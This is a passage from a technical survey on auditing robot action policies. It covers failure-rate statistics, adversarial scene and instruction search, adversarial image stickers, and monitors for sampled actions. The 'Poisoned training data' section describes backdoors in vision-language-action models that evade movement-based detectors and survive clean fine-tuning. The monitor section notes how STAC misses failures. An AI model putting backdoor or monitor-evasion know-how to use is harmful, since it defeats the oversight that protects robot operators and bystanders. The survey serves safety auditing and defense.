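A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from every VLA's activations with over 99% accuracy, even on tasks where changing the instruction barely affected behavior. In one test on π0.5, removing a feature associated with a particular concept left success at 93%, while removing one that predicted the arm's motion reduced success by 14 percentage points.

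A feature may still matter even if removing it changes nothing, because other features can carry the same information. In tests by Grant and colleagues, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

A sparse autoencoder can also reproduce activations accurately but lose information the policy depends on. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of OpenVLA with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of their variance, and the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. They attribute the drop to OpenVLA's discrete actions, because a small error can lead the policy to select the wrong one. π0.5 succeeded at least 95% of the time with every reconstruction they tested.

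When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions in a chunk before reconstructing them, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. An auditor should therefore run the policy with the reconstructed activations before relying on any feature found in them.

### Explaining a choice between modes

These internal experiments compare tasks, instructions, speeds or events. They don't explain why two noise vectors lead the policy to pass an obstacle on different sides in the same scene. Zhang and colleagues' response test on Push-T comes closer to explaining this because it measures how strongly the denoiser reacts to the noisy action.

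An auditor can also find out when a particular draw settled on its mode. They replay the draw once for each sampling step, shifting the noisy action slightly at that step, and check whether the final mode changes. The draw in the first section's table started from 0.5 and ended at +1. Subtracting 0.35 from the noisy action at t = 0.6 or t = 0.4 makes it end on the other side of the obstacle, but the same shift at t = 1, 0.8 or 0.2 does not. The draw was easiest to redirect in the middle of sampling, when it was closest to the boundary between the modes.

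An auditor with access to the weights can look for the part of the network that determines which mode is chosen. They take two noise vectors that lead to different modes and record the activations for each. They then copy activations from one draw into the other at the sensitive steps, one layer at a time, to see whether the mode changes. As a control, they copy activations from a third draw that ends in the same mode as the altered draw originally did. Early layers are the most informative, because copying the last layer's activations just copies the output.

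A probe might show how early in denoising the choice can be detected. Khayatan and colleagues distinguished fast motions from slow ones with over 93% accuracy using activations from SmolVLA's deeper layers at the first denoising step, when the action was still pure noise. But their data came from many scenes, so their probe may have relied on the scene. To study the effect of the noise, the auditor should train and test the probe on draws from a single observation.

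## Estimating how often a rare unsafe action occurs

Tracing an unsafe action to its cause doesn't show how often the policy will produce another. To estimate that, an auditor has to decide what counts as unsafe, choose a unit for the rate, and work out how much the available tests can prove.

### Choosing the unit

The same risk has very different values per draw, per rollout and per hour. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a diffusion policy that takes ten actions a second and executes eight before sampling again. That is 4,500 draws an hour, compared with 7,200 in the first section's example. If one draw in 100,000 were unsafe, the Toyota policy would produce an unsafe draw about every 22 hours, and the robot in that example about every 14. Executing half as many actions per chunk would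 double the hourly rate of unsafe draws if the risk per draw stayed the same.

A rate per draw measures how often the sampler produces an unsafe action. A rate per rollout is better for outcomes such as collisions, because the robot may correct a bad chunk of actions before harm occurs. Operators usually need a rate per hour or, for cars, per mile. An auditor who converts between these units should state the number of draws per second and the length of a rollout.

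The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. If only safety violations counted, a policy could look safe by ending every rollout early. The combined definition suits a buyer deciding whether to accept a policy, but it hides how many of the failures were dangerous. A safety audit should report unsafe rollouts separately, along with the number of rollouts that ended early.

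### What a clean test proves

Suppose n independent trials produce no unsafe action. If the true probability of one is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

If a policy completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is close to 3/n for large n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this rule to show that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. The auditor has to know n, but researchers often don't report it. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 give the number of trials behind a reported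 success rate.

One failure in 50 trials raises the limit from 5.8% to 9.1%. The 9.1% figure comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which GS and colleagues use because it is exact for any number of trials. The method sets the limit at the value of p for which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 5%.

Even a very low limit can leave a lot of risk. A robot that draws twice a second for eight hours makes 57,600 draws. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unsafe, which 300,000 clean draws would barely rule out, the chance of at least one unsafe draw during the shift is

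1 − (1 − 0.00001)^57,600 ≈ 44%

This assumes that the draws are independent, which they seldom are. Successive draws come from nearly the same scene, and the robot's earlier motion affects which mode it samples next. Suppose all the risk comes from 1% of shifts, perhaps when someone works beside the robot, and the probability during those shifts is 1 in 1,000 per draw. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of unsafe draws per shift is still 0.58. But only 1% of shifts would contain any unsafe draws, and each of those would probably contain dozens.

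### Noise risk and scene risk

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) splits the probability of a rare failure into two factors: δ, the probability of meeting a scene where the failure can happen, and ε, the probability that it happens in such a scene. A one-in-a-million failure could come from a one-in-a-thousand scene where the policy samples the unsafe action once in a thousand times, or from a one-in-a-million scene where it always does.

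A 1% failure rate could mean a 1% chance of failure in every scene or certain failure in 1% of scenes. A test with one draw per scene can't tell these cases apart. If the auditor makes 100 draws in each of 100 scenes, a policy of the first kind will fail at least once in about 63 scenes, while a policy of the second kind will fail on every draw in perhaps one scene and never in the rest.

There is also a 37% chance that the 100 scenes include none of the bad ones. The auditor would then have 10,000 draws with no failures, and treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, when the true rate is more than 30 times higher. Only the 100 scenes are independent, so the upper limit on the share of bad scenes is 3%.

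Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran π0.5 repeatedly in the same simulated scenes. On four tasks, three runs of the same scene gave different outcomes in 39 to 60% of scenes. When they also fixed the sampling noise, all three runs had the same outcome in each of the 100 scenes they tested, so the differences came entirely from the sampler.

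Their results also show how much of the variation in success comes from sampling noise. After a failure, a second run of the same scene would always fail if the scene alone determined the outcome, and would succeed at the policy's overall rate if the noise alone did. The share of the variance that comes from sampling is therefore the success rate after a failure divided by the overall success rate.

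| Task | Overall success | Success when re-run after a failure | Share from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 43.2% | 80% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 43.3% | 71% |
| Place an object on the left | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| Place an object on the right | 34.0% | 21.5% | 63% |

These are ordinary failures, and rare unsafe actions may depend on the scene more or less than these do. The calculation still shows why repeated runs of one scene shouldn't count as independent trials. For placing an object on the left, 972 rollouts in 324 scenes carry about as much information as 508 independent ones. Sheng and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole scenes, with all their repeats, when they compute confidence intervals.

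Fixing the noise makes a test repeatable, but the result then depends on the chosen seed, as *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found with an earlier GR00T model. Repeating a test with fresh noise can also overturn its conclusion. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), an effect of combined disturbances on π0.5 was −7 percentage points (95% interval −13.5 to −0.5), but an independent repetition gave −3 points.

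Some variation in success rates has no known source. Sheng and colleagues ran the hammer task in eleven rounds, with identical code and the same 324 pairs of rollouts. The success rate without any correction varied by 14.5 percentage points between rounds, while chance alone would produce about 9 if the pairs were independent. They found no trend over time and do not attribute the excess to any cause. An auditor can reduce this problem by spreading rollouts over several sessions.

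### Resampling noise offline

Drawing more actions from a recorded observation takes less time than running the robot. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu et al., 2026) reports 0.15 seconds per draw for π0.5 on one RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, 300,000 draws take 12.5 hours, while a robot drawing two actions a second would have to move for about 42 hours to produce as many. Repeated draws from the same observation can be faster still, because the vision-language part of the model has to run only once.

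However, a sampled chunk shows only the motion that the policy commanded. The auditor can calculate whether the arm would enter the space around a person, but needs a simulator or a real robot to find out whether the gripper would drop a heavy object.

The most efficient approach is to flag dangerous-looking chunks with a rule and run only some of the chunks in full, but the unflagged chunks limit what this can prove. Suppose the rule flags one chunk in 10,000, and 300 simulated rollouts from unflagged chunks are all safe. The upper limit on the risk from unflagged chunks is then 1%, which is 100 times the share of flagged ones. Offline sampling can measure very precisely how often the policy produces a danger the auditor has already defined, but it provides little information about dangers the rule misses.

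### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of Go2, a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. Finding one failure takes about 2,800 rollouts on average, and finding 100 takes about 280,000.

Importance sampling draws more often from the regions where failures are likely and corrects for having done so. If the policy's noise has density p(u) and the auditor draws from another density q(u), the estimate is

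P̂ = (1/N) Σ_i [p(u_i)/q(u_i)] · 1[u_i leads to an unsafe action]

The indicator 1[…] is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q weights each draw and is small for noise that the auditor draws more often than the policy would.

For example, suppose the noise is a single Gaussian number and the action is unsafe whenever that number exceeds 4.265, which happens with probability 1 in 100,000. If the auditor draws from a Gaussian centered at 4.265 instead of 0, half the draws are unsafe. With 1,000 draws, the estimate has a standard error of about 7% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 21 million draws to match that precision.

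The auditor has to know roughly where the unsafe noise lies. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that the efficiency of such methods depends entirely on how well the new distribution matches the failure region. If noise below −4.265 were also unsafe, the true probability would double, but the 1,000 draws would almost certainly include none from that side. The estimate would then be half the true value, and its standard error would not reflect the missed region.

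The auditor can limit extreme weights by taking some of the draws from the original distribution. If these make up 10% of all draws, no weight can exceed 10. But 100 of these draws would still almost certainly miss the other unsafe region. Complete rollouts are harder still, because a rollout's weight is the product of its draws' weights, and a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

### Subset simulation

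Subset simulation finds the unsafe region in stages. It needs a graded measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between the arm and a person, because a yes-or-no label can't show which safe draws came closest to being unsafe. For a fixed observation, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 noise vectors, run the sampler on each and compute the distance to the person.
2. Keep the 100 vectors with the smallest distances. The largest distance among them becomes the threshold for this level.
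3. Change each kept vector u slightly, to √(1 − s²)·u + s·w, where w is fresh Gaussian noise and s is a small number. Accept the new vector if its distance is below the threshold; otherwise, count the old one again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 1,000 vectors below the threshold, then return to step 2.
5. Stop when the next threshold would lie inside the unsafe region, and multiply the shares from all the levels.

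Each level has a probability of 0.1 given the one before. If the threshold reaches the edge of the unsafe region after five levels, the estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

This takes about 4,600 draws. If the draws at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million draws to match it. The real error is larger because each vector resembles the one it came from.

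The method can fail when a policy has distinct modes. If every draw in the safe mode keeps nearly the same distance from the person, the distances don't indicate which noise lies closest to the unsafe mode. The vectors can also gather around one unsafe region and miss another. Running the method several times from new draws, or starting some vectors in every known mode, may reveal either problem. If the sampler adds noise at each step, u also has to include all those noise vectors.

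Gökmen and colleagues applied subset simulation to 205 recorded draws in which π0.5 had failed, often because it reached for the wrong object. For each observation, they estimated the probability that ordinary noise would produce a chunk ending within 2 cm of the correct target. The median estimate was about 10⁻²². At that probability and 0.15 seconds per draw, ordinary sampling would take about 48 trillion years on average to produce one such chunk.

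The rare event here was a correct action, but an auditor could estimate how often an unsafe one occurs in the same way. An estimate this small is hard to check, and the chains could have missed an easier route to the target. But even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1,000, drawing more candidates from the same observation would not have helped these policies.

Finding noise that produces an action doesn't show that the policy will ever draw that noise. On a separate set of 83 draws, Gökmen and colleagues optimized the noise with gradients and reached the target every time within 100 steps. They had chosen these draws because another steering method had succeeded on them. The optimized noise vectors had a median length of 37.7, compared with 17.9 for ordinary noise with the same number of entries (320). The probability of drawing a vector at least that long is below 10⁻¹³⁵.

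Even that number doesn't measure how rare the action is, because the optimizer stops when it finds noise that produces the action, which may not be the most likely noise that does so. In a simple two-dimensional version, noise optimization succeeded in 89.7% of cases after 1,000 steps. When Gökmen and colleagues restricted the noise to lengths that include 99.9999% of ordinary draws, optimization succeeded in only 7% after 300 steps. An auditor who finds unsafe noise by optimization should therefore report its length and estimate the probability of the unsafe action separately.

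### Combining simulation with real trials

Rollouts on real machines are slow and give noisy results. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports repeated tests in which the number of successes in ten trials differed by two on average. Simulation can supply many more rollouts, but its errors can bias the result.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this bias with a method called SureSim. They simulate every test scene, run a random subset of the scenes on the real robot as well, and compute

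estimate = (average simulated result over all scenes) + (average of real minus simulated result over the paired scenes)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 of those scenes, it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 35 times on the real robot. That difference of 6 in 50 gives a correction of −12 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 68%. The method gives a confidence interval that is valid for any sample size, provided the scenes are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

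In tests with a diffusion policy and π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, SureSim needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials to reach similarly tight intervals. It gave no benefit when the simulator differed too much from reality.

The number of real trials still limits how well an audit can detect rare dangers. If the real robot has a dangerous failure in 1% of rollouts, but that failure never occurs in the simulator, 50 paired trials will all miss it about 61% of the time, no matter how many simulated rollouts are added.

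### Stopping a test early

Auditors often want to stop a test as soon as the result looks clear, but the limits above apply only if they fix the number of trials in advance. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean rollouts, and a policy that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If the auditor restarts the count after each failure, the chance of passing within four attempts rises to about 18%, and it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

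Sequential tests allow the auditor to check the results after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce one called N-SCORE for comparing two policies. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of rollouts, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is set from earlier results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the score reaches 20. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials.

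The same idea works for a single failure rate. To test whether the rate is below 1%, the auditor can multiply the score after each rollout by 1 + ξ(0.01 − f), where f is 1 for an unsafe rollout and 0 for a safe one. With the largest allowed value, ξ = 1/0.99, the score passes 20 after 299 safe rollouts, as before, but one unsafe rollout reduces it to zero permanently. With ξ = 0.5, the score needs 601 safe rollouts to pass 20, but one unsafe rollout only raises that number to 738. The auditor should choose ξ before the test begins.

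### The Toyota Research Institute protocol

The Toyota team designed its protocol to compare policies fairly. Evaluators test the policies in bundles, running every policy once from the same starting arrangement of objects, in random order and without knowing which policy is running. Changes in lighting or wear on the robot therefore affect all the policies about equally. To reset the scene, the evaluator matches the live camera image to a transparent overlay of the intended arrangement.

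The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 times in simulation. They reported the full range of plausible success rates instead of only the average. To compare policies, they used a sequential test that kept the overall error rate at 5% for each comparison of several policies.

These numbers suit the team's goal of comparing policies on tasks designed for success rates around 50%, but they are far too small to estimate how often rare dangers occur. Fifty rollouts without an unsafe action put an upper limit of 5.8% on its rate, and 200 put the limit at 1.5%. The results also describe individual checkpoints and don't account for randomness in training, which determined which mode a policy kept in the Push-T experiments.

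Human scoring errors also limit how well an audit can estimate rare events. A separate group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the original success label in 2.31% of them. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 50% and 70%, but they would far outnumber the real cases of a danger that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts. An audit of rare events needs automatic measurements, such as contact force or distance to a person, and at least two people should review every rollout that comes close to the safety limit.

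### Scenes outside the test

No bound covers scenes that the test distribution leaves out. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, states that its intervals exclude uncertainty about the choice of tasks. GS and colleagues repeat their tests with different amounts of sensor and actuator noise to cover more conditions, and certify a policy only where its upper limit stays below a chosen threshold, but this method covers only the disturbances they simulate.

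Even a very large test may not show that unsafe actions are rare if it leaves out a small share of the scenes the robot will meet. Suppose 300,000 independent clean draws put the upper limit on the rate of unsafe actions at 1 in 100,000, but 0.1% of draws in operation come from scenes unlike any in the test. The data don't rule out that all of those draws are unsafe, so the limit for the whole operation is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. More draws from the original scenes cannot lower it. An auditor can deliberately search for dangerous scenes, but still has to find out how often the robot will meet them.

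## Searching for unsafe behavior on purpose

An auditor can find dangerous scenes much faster by using the result of each test to choose the next one. In random testing, most rollouts cover situations the policy handles well. A search moves towards the scenes, objects, instructions or noise that bring the robot closest to an accident.

The share of failures in a search depends on which tests the auditor chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a scripted controller for a robot arm in simulation. The controller succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 trials spread evenly over conditions such as friction and object mass, and in 63.9% of another 10,000 trials concentrated where success and failure were about equally likely. Neither figure estimates the success rate in a factory, where some conditions are far more common than others.

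### What an auditor can vary

One option is to change the scene. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene with 25 numbers for object positions, camera, lighting and colors. An optimizer proposes eight scenes at a time, the policy runs four times in each, and the optimizer shifts towards scenes with more failures. It also favors scenes that produce unfamiliar activations in the policy's network, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

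Zhao and colleagues want successful rollouts for retraining, so they give a scene no credit if all four rollouts fail. An auditor should keep those scenes. A policy that succeeds in a scene 10% of the time would still fail all four rollouts about 66% of the time.

Another way to find failures is to reword the robot's instructions. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) asks a vision-language model for new instructions and shows it earlier ones that made the robot fail. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches across eight styles of instruction, such as slang and technical vocabulary. It scores each instruction by p(1−p), where p is the robot's success rate. The score is highest at 50%, which steers the search away from gibberish that always fails. In one example, the robot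 pushes a Coke can when told to "push coke can" but misses it when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

Rewording an instruction reveals little if the policy ignores it. Srikanth and colleagues left out one set of simulated tasks because each task had its own starting layout, and the vision-language-action models (VLAs) could solve the tasks from the images alone.

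An auditor can also search the initial noise. In one scene, Gökmen and colleagues used an optimizer to find a motion that 64 random draws had missed. However, the sampler may almost never draw such noise (see the previous section), so the search should keep the noise close to its usual length. When Liu and colleagues applied an existing noise-steering method to Cosmos3-Edge, it produced noise at 0.003 times the usual length, and the policy never succeeded. An auditor whose search is unrestricted could mistake such a result for a failure of the policy.

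### Moving a hazard into the robot's path

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, add one hazardous or fragile object to a scene where the robot normally does its task safely. They first record ordinary rollouts to see where the gripper travels, closes or moves back and forth, and put the object in one of those places. Then they repeat four steps:

1. Run the policy once.
2. Find the point where the gripper came closest to the object or, if the danger lies in picking the object up, where it closed nearest to it.
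3. Move the object 1 cm towards that point, or less if it would overlap something.
4. Stop if the robot has committed the violation.

The search doesn't need the policy's weights. Its stated goal is to maximize

E[J_C(τ)]

where J_C(τ) is the safety cost of rollout τ and the average E covers the randomness of the policy. The task must also remain possible, so that the robot can't avoid the danger only by giving up.

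Within ten moves, RedVLA triggered violations in 95.5% of cases for π0.5 and 64.9% for OpenVLA, the highest and lowest rates among the six models. More capable models tended to be less safe. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary trials, compared with 76.5% for the original, but its violation rate was also higher, at 90.5%. One likely reason is that a robot that often fails to reach an object also often fails to reach the hazard beside it.

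The 95.5% overstates how reliably the finished scenes cause violations. When RedVLA reran π0.5 in the scenes found with it, a single run produced the violation 59.3% of the time. A drop is expected when a search stops at the first violation, because some of those violations come from unlucky draws. Moving the object made little difference for π0.5, which committed the violation in 57% of single runs before any moves. Across all the models, the moves raised the violation rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points.

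The unsafe behavior also appeared on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The team put either a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path. In ten trials per task, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80% of the time.

The team then used its simulated rollouts to train SimpleVLA-Guard, which reads π0's internal features and stops the robot when it estimates that the risk is high. It reduced violations from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it had trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. On the new tasks, it also lowered the success rate in ordinary scenes by 10 percentage points.

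### Testing edited scenes in a video model

Some scenes are too dangerous or too expensive to build. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a given motion. An image editor changes the first picture, for example by adding an unfamiliar object. The policy receives the predicted images, chooses its next motion, and repeats this for eight seconds.

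The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. For its best policy, the simulator predicted that extra objects on the table would lower the success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The results of the real trials were close to these predictions. The ranking error was 0.06, so when the simulator put two conditions in the wrong order, their real success rates usually differed little. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with only four kinds of edit to compare, this falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

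Predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, so the simulator is better for choosing which changes to test in the real world than for estimating a failure rate.

The team looked for unsafe behavior by having the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team reproduced both behaviors with real props. Because the team published examples instead of counts, the results don't show how many simulated dangers would fail to appear on a real robot.

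Such false alarms are possible because the video model sometimes invents objects while the gripper is touching something, and an invented object could create a false collision. A real collision could also be hidden if an object is missing from the video. Eight seconds is also too short to show dangers that develop slowly.

### Changing the shape of an object

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. A vision-language model picks points on the surface of a digital object, and their program moves those points while keeping the surface smooth. The program tries many versions in a simulator, keeps the ones that cause the most failures and changes them again.

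On 22 household objects, the search reduced a grasping system's success rate by 76.3% relative to the original shapes. Random deformations of the same points reduced it by 65.1%, so most of the reduction didn't require a search. However, the search halved the success rate in about seven rounds instead of ten.

The team then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on real robot arms. The success rate for inserting a plug fell from 90% with the original to 22.5% and 55% with two altered versions, each tested 40 times. The simulator had predicted 25% and 45%. Retraining on each altered plug raised success on that plug to 90% and 82.5%, but this doesn't show that the policies would handle a third shape.

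None of these policies used diffusion or flow matching. An auditor could apply the same search to a policy that does, but would need to test each shape with many noise vectors to avoid selecting shapes on which the policy failed by chance.

### Manipulated images

The searches so far look for dangers that could arise by accident. An attacker can instead design an input to cause a failure. In a generative action model, the denoiser uses the camera image at every step, so a small change to the image can repeatedly push the noisy action in one direction.

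In the obstacle example, suppose a manipulated image raises every prediction of the clean action by 0.2. With the five-step sampler, the noise threshold between the two sides moves from 0 to about −0.29, and 61% of draws pass on the +1 side instead of 50%. A single draw may not show this shift, so the auditor has to compare many draws, as in a counterfactual query.

Researchers used the Diffusion Policy Attacker in 2024 to show that diffusion policies are vulnerable to disturbed images. A later benchmark found π0 fairly resistant to simple attacks, but *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) showed that this was largely because those attacks ignored the denoising process. Its attack uses a patterned sticker on the gripper that fills about 2% of the wrist camera's image. On simulated tasks that π0 could otherwise solve, the sticker made it fail 99.8% of the time, and it made π0.5 fail nearly every such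 task.

The attacker needs the model's weights to design the sticker, but doesn't need access to the robot's software afterwards. Several π models are public, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has the weights if the robot runs one of these models unchanged.

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't have the weights but can query the model and alter the camera images before they reach it. The attack reduced one world action model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. Li and colleagues don't claim that the same changes would work as a physical pattern, so protecting the connection between camera and model would block this version of the attack.

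Both attacks aim to make the task fail, not to produce a chosen dangerous motion. An attack would count as successful whether the robot stopped or hit a person, so an auditor has to record how the robot moved as well as whether the task failed.

One defense is to train the policy on disturbances designed to be as harmful as possible. In *RobustVLA* (2025), the policy's success rate under disturbed actions rose from 44.5% to 53.3% as its worst-case training error fell. This result doesn't cover attacks on the camera images.

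### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add demonstrations to a training dataset may be able to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. During training, the denoiser learns to move towards one action in ordinary scenes and another when the trigger is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the policy works normally without the trigger.

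The attack in *State Backdoor* (2026) requires the least access. The attacker can change the data used for fine-tuning but knows nothing about the model. The arm's starting position triggers the attack, which is meant to make the task fail, for example by making the arm drop the object. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) tests a trigger word on a real robot and warns that a single contributor could poison a dataset shared by many developers.

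Other attacks aim for sustained control over the robot's motion. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports achieving this, including on a real robot, with 1% of the training data poisoned. But the attacker in that paper also controls the training process, so the result doesn't show that poisoning 1% of a public dataset would be enough.

*FlowHijack* (2026) targets flow-matching VLAs and also assumes the attacker controls training. Its malicious motions resemble normal ones closely enough to evade detectors based on movement. Fine-tuning the model on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. Behavioral tests alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor, so an auditor should also check who supplied the demonstrations and the starting weights.

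### Confirming a failure

A search keeps the tests that failed, including those that failed through bad luck. Suppose an auditor runs 100 scenes once each, and the robot has a 5% chance of a violation in every scene. About five scenes will produce a violation. If the auditor runs those five again, they will produce an average of only 0.25 violations in total. Auditors should therefore confirm a failure with fresh runs and not count the run that found it.

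The auditor first replays the logged scene with its original noise to check that the violation recurs, then reruns the same scene perhaps 20 times with new noise. If all 20 runs produce the violation, its probability in that scene is at least 86% with 95% confidence. If none do, the probability is at most 13.9% with the same confidence, and the original failure probably came from a rare noise draw.

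RedVLA's results show that the chance of a violation can vary between scenes. If every scene found with π0.5 had the same 59.3% chance of a violation per run, five runs would include at least one violation 98.9% of the time. The actual figure was 87.7%, so about one scene in eight produced no violations in five runs.

The remedy depends on how often the policy's draws in a scene are unsafe. If unsafe draws are rare, a verifier may be able to reject them and choose a safe one from the same scene. If nearly every draw is unsafe, drawing again won't help, and the operator has to keep the robot out of the scene or change the policy. To estimate the overall risk, the auditor needs to know how often the robot will encounter the scene. When unsafe draws are rare, the auditor also needs their probability within the scene, which can be estimated with methods such as subset simulation.

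Next, the auditor changes the scene slightly, for example by moving the object a few millimeters or dimming the light, and runs each version with several noise vectors. A failure that persists across many versions is more likely to occur in operation, while one that disappears after a tiny change may come from an error in the simulator.

Running the scene in a second simulator can help tell these apart, but if the results differ, that difference also needs explaining. Kim fine-tuned a GR00T model that succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another. Kim attributes the difference to the change of simulator. However, the other six VLAs also failed every scenario, which could point to a mismatch in how the new simulator presented images or carried out actions.

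Tests on hardware should use harmless substitutes, such as a foam hand or a blunt knife. A failure that occurs in most simulated runs should appear within a few real ones. One that depends on a rare draw probably won't, and reusing the noise from the simulated run may not help because the real scene differs from the simulated one. When Gökmen and colleagues applied noise changes found in one scene to scenes from other tasks, only 35.5% shifted the arm's predicted endpoint to within 2 cm of the original shift. The auditor can instead set up the real scene, record what the robot's cameras show, and sample thousands of action chunks from the policy for that observation without moving the arm.

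## Monitoring sampled actions during operation

No test can include every scene a robot will meet, so operators also need a monitor, a program that checks the policy while the robot works. Most monitors compute a score each time the policy samples a new chunk of actions, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score has to rise before something goes wrong but stay low during normal work.

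### Why disagreement among samples is ambiguous

An obvious score is how much the samples for the same observation differ. A policy whose samples differ widely may be confused, but it may also have several good options. In the obstacle example, a policy that passes on either side equally often samples −1 and +1, with a variance of 1. A confused policy that samples uniformly between −1 and +1 has a variance of only 1/3. A monitor that used variance would therefore rate the confused policy as more reliable.

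*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy instead. If the monitor divides the range into ten bins, the first policy fills two of them evenly and has an entropy of 1 bit, while the confused policy fills all ten evenly and has 3.3 bits. The paper's score is the sum of the entropies at each future time step in the chunk. Entropy doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because a policy with 16 equally likely valid routes would have 4 bits.

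### Comparing successive chunks

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measure how much a policy's plans change from one decision to the next. Their score, STAC, compares batches of sampled chunks:

η = Σ_i D(P_i, Q_(i+1))

P_i is the distribution of actions that the policy planned at decision i but has not yet executed. Q_(i+1) is the distribution of actions it samples for the same time steps at the next decision. D is a statistical distance between the two.

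The STAC score can rise during normal operation. When a robot starts to pass an obstacle on the left, its samples change from an even split to nearly all left, which increases the score. STAC can also miss a mode switch that comes purely from the noise. If the samples stay evenly split at every decision, the distance is zero, even when successive draws send the robot left and then right.

Comparing only the chunks that the robot actually uses avoids this second problem and needs no extra samples. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, take the average difference between the unexecuted part of the old chunk and the matching part of the new one, divided by how far the new chunk moves. They then smooth the result:

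s_new = 0.9·s_old + 0.1·(latest difference)

Smoothing prevents alarms when the policy changes its plan once for a good reason, but a single dangerous switch also raises the score by only a tenth of its size.

Both methods need overlapping chunks. In one simulated test, STAC detected only 6% of π0.5's failures because the policy finished each chunk before sampling the next.

A policy can also be consistent and wrong, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues' Sentinel therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. On simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel detected 93%, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. But GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took 14 seconds on average to answer,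 during which a robot that takes 50 actions a second would take 700 actions.

### Recognizing unfamiliar observations

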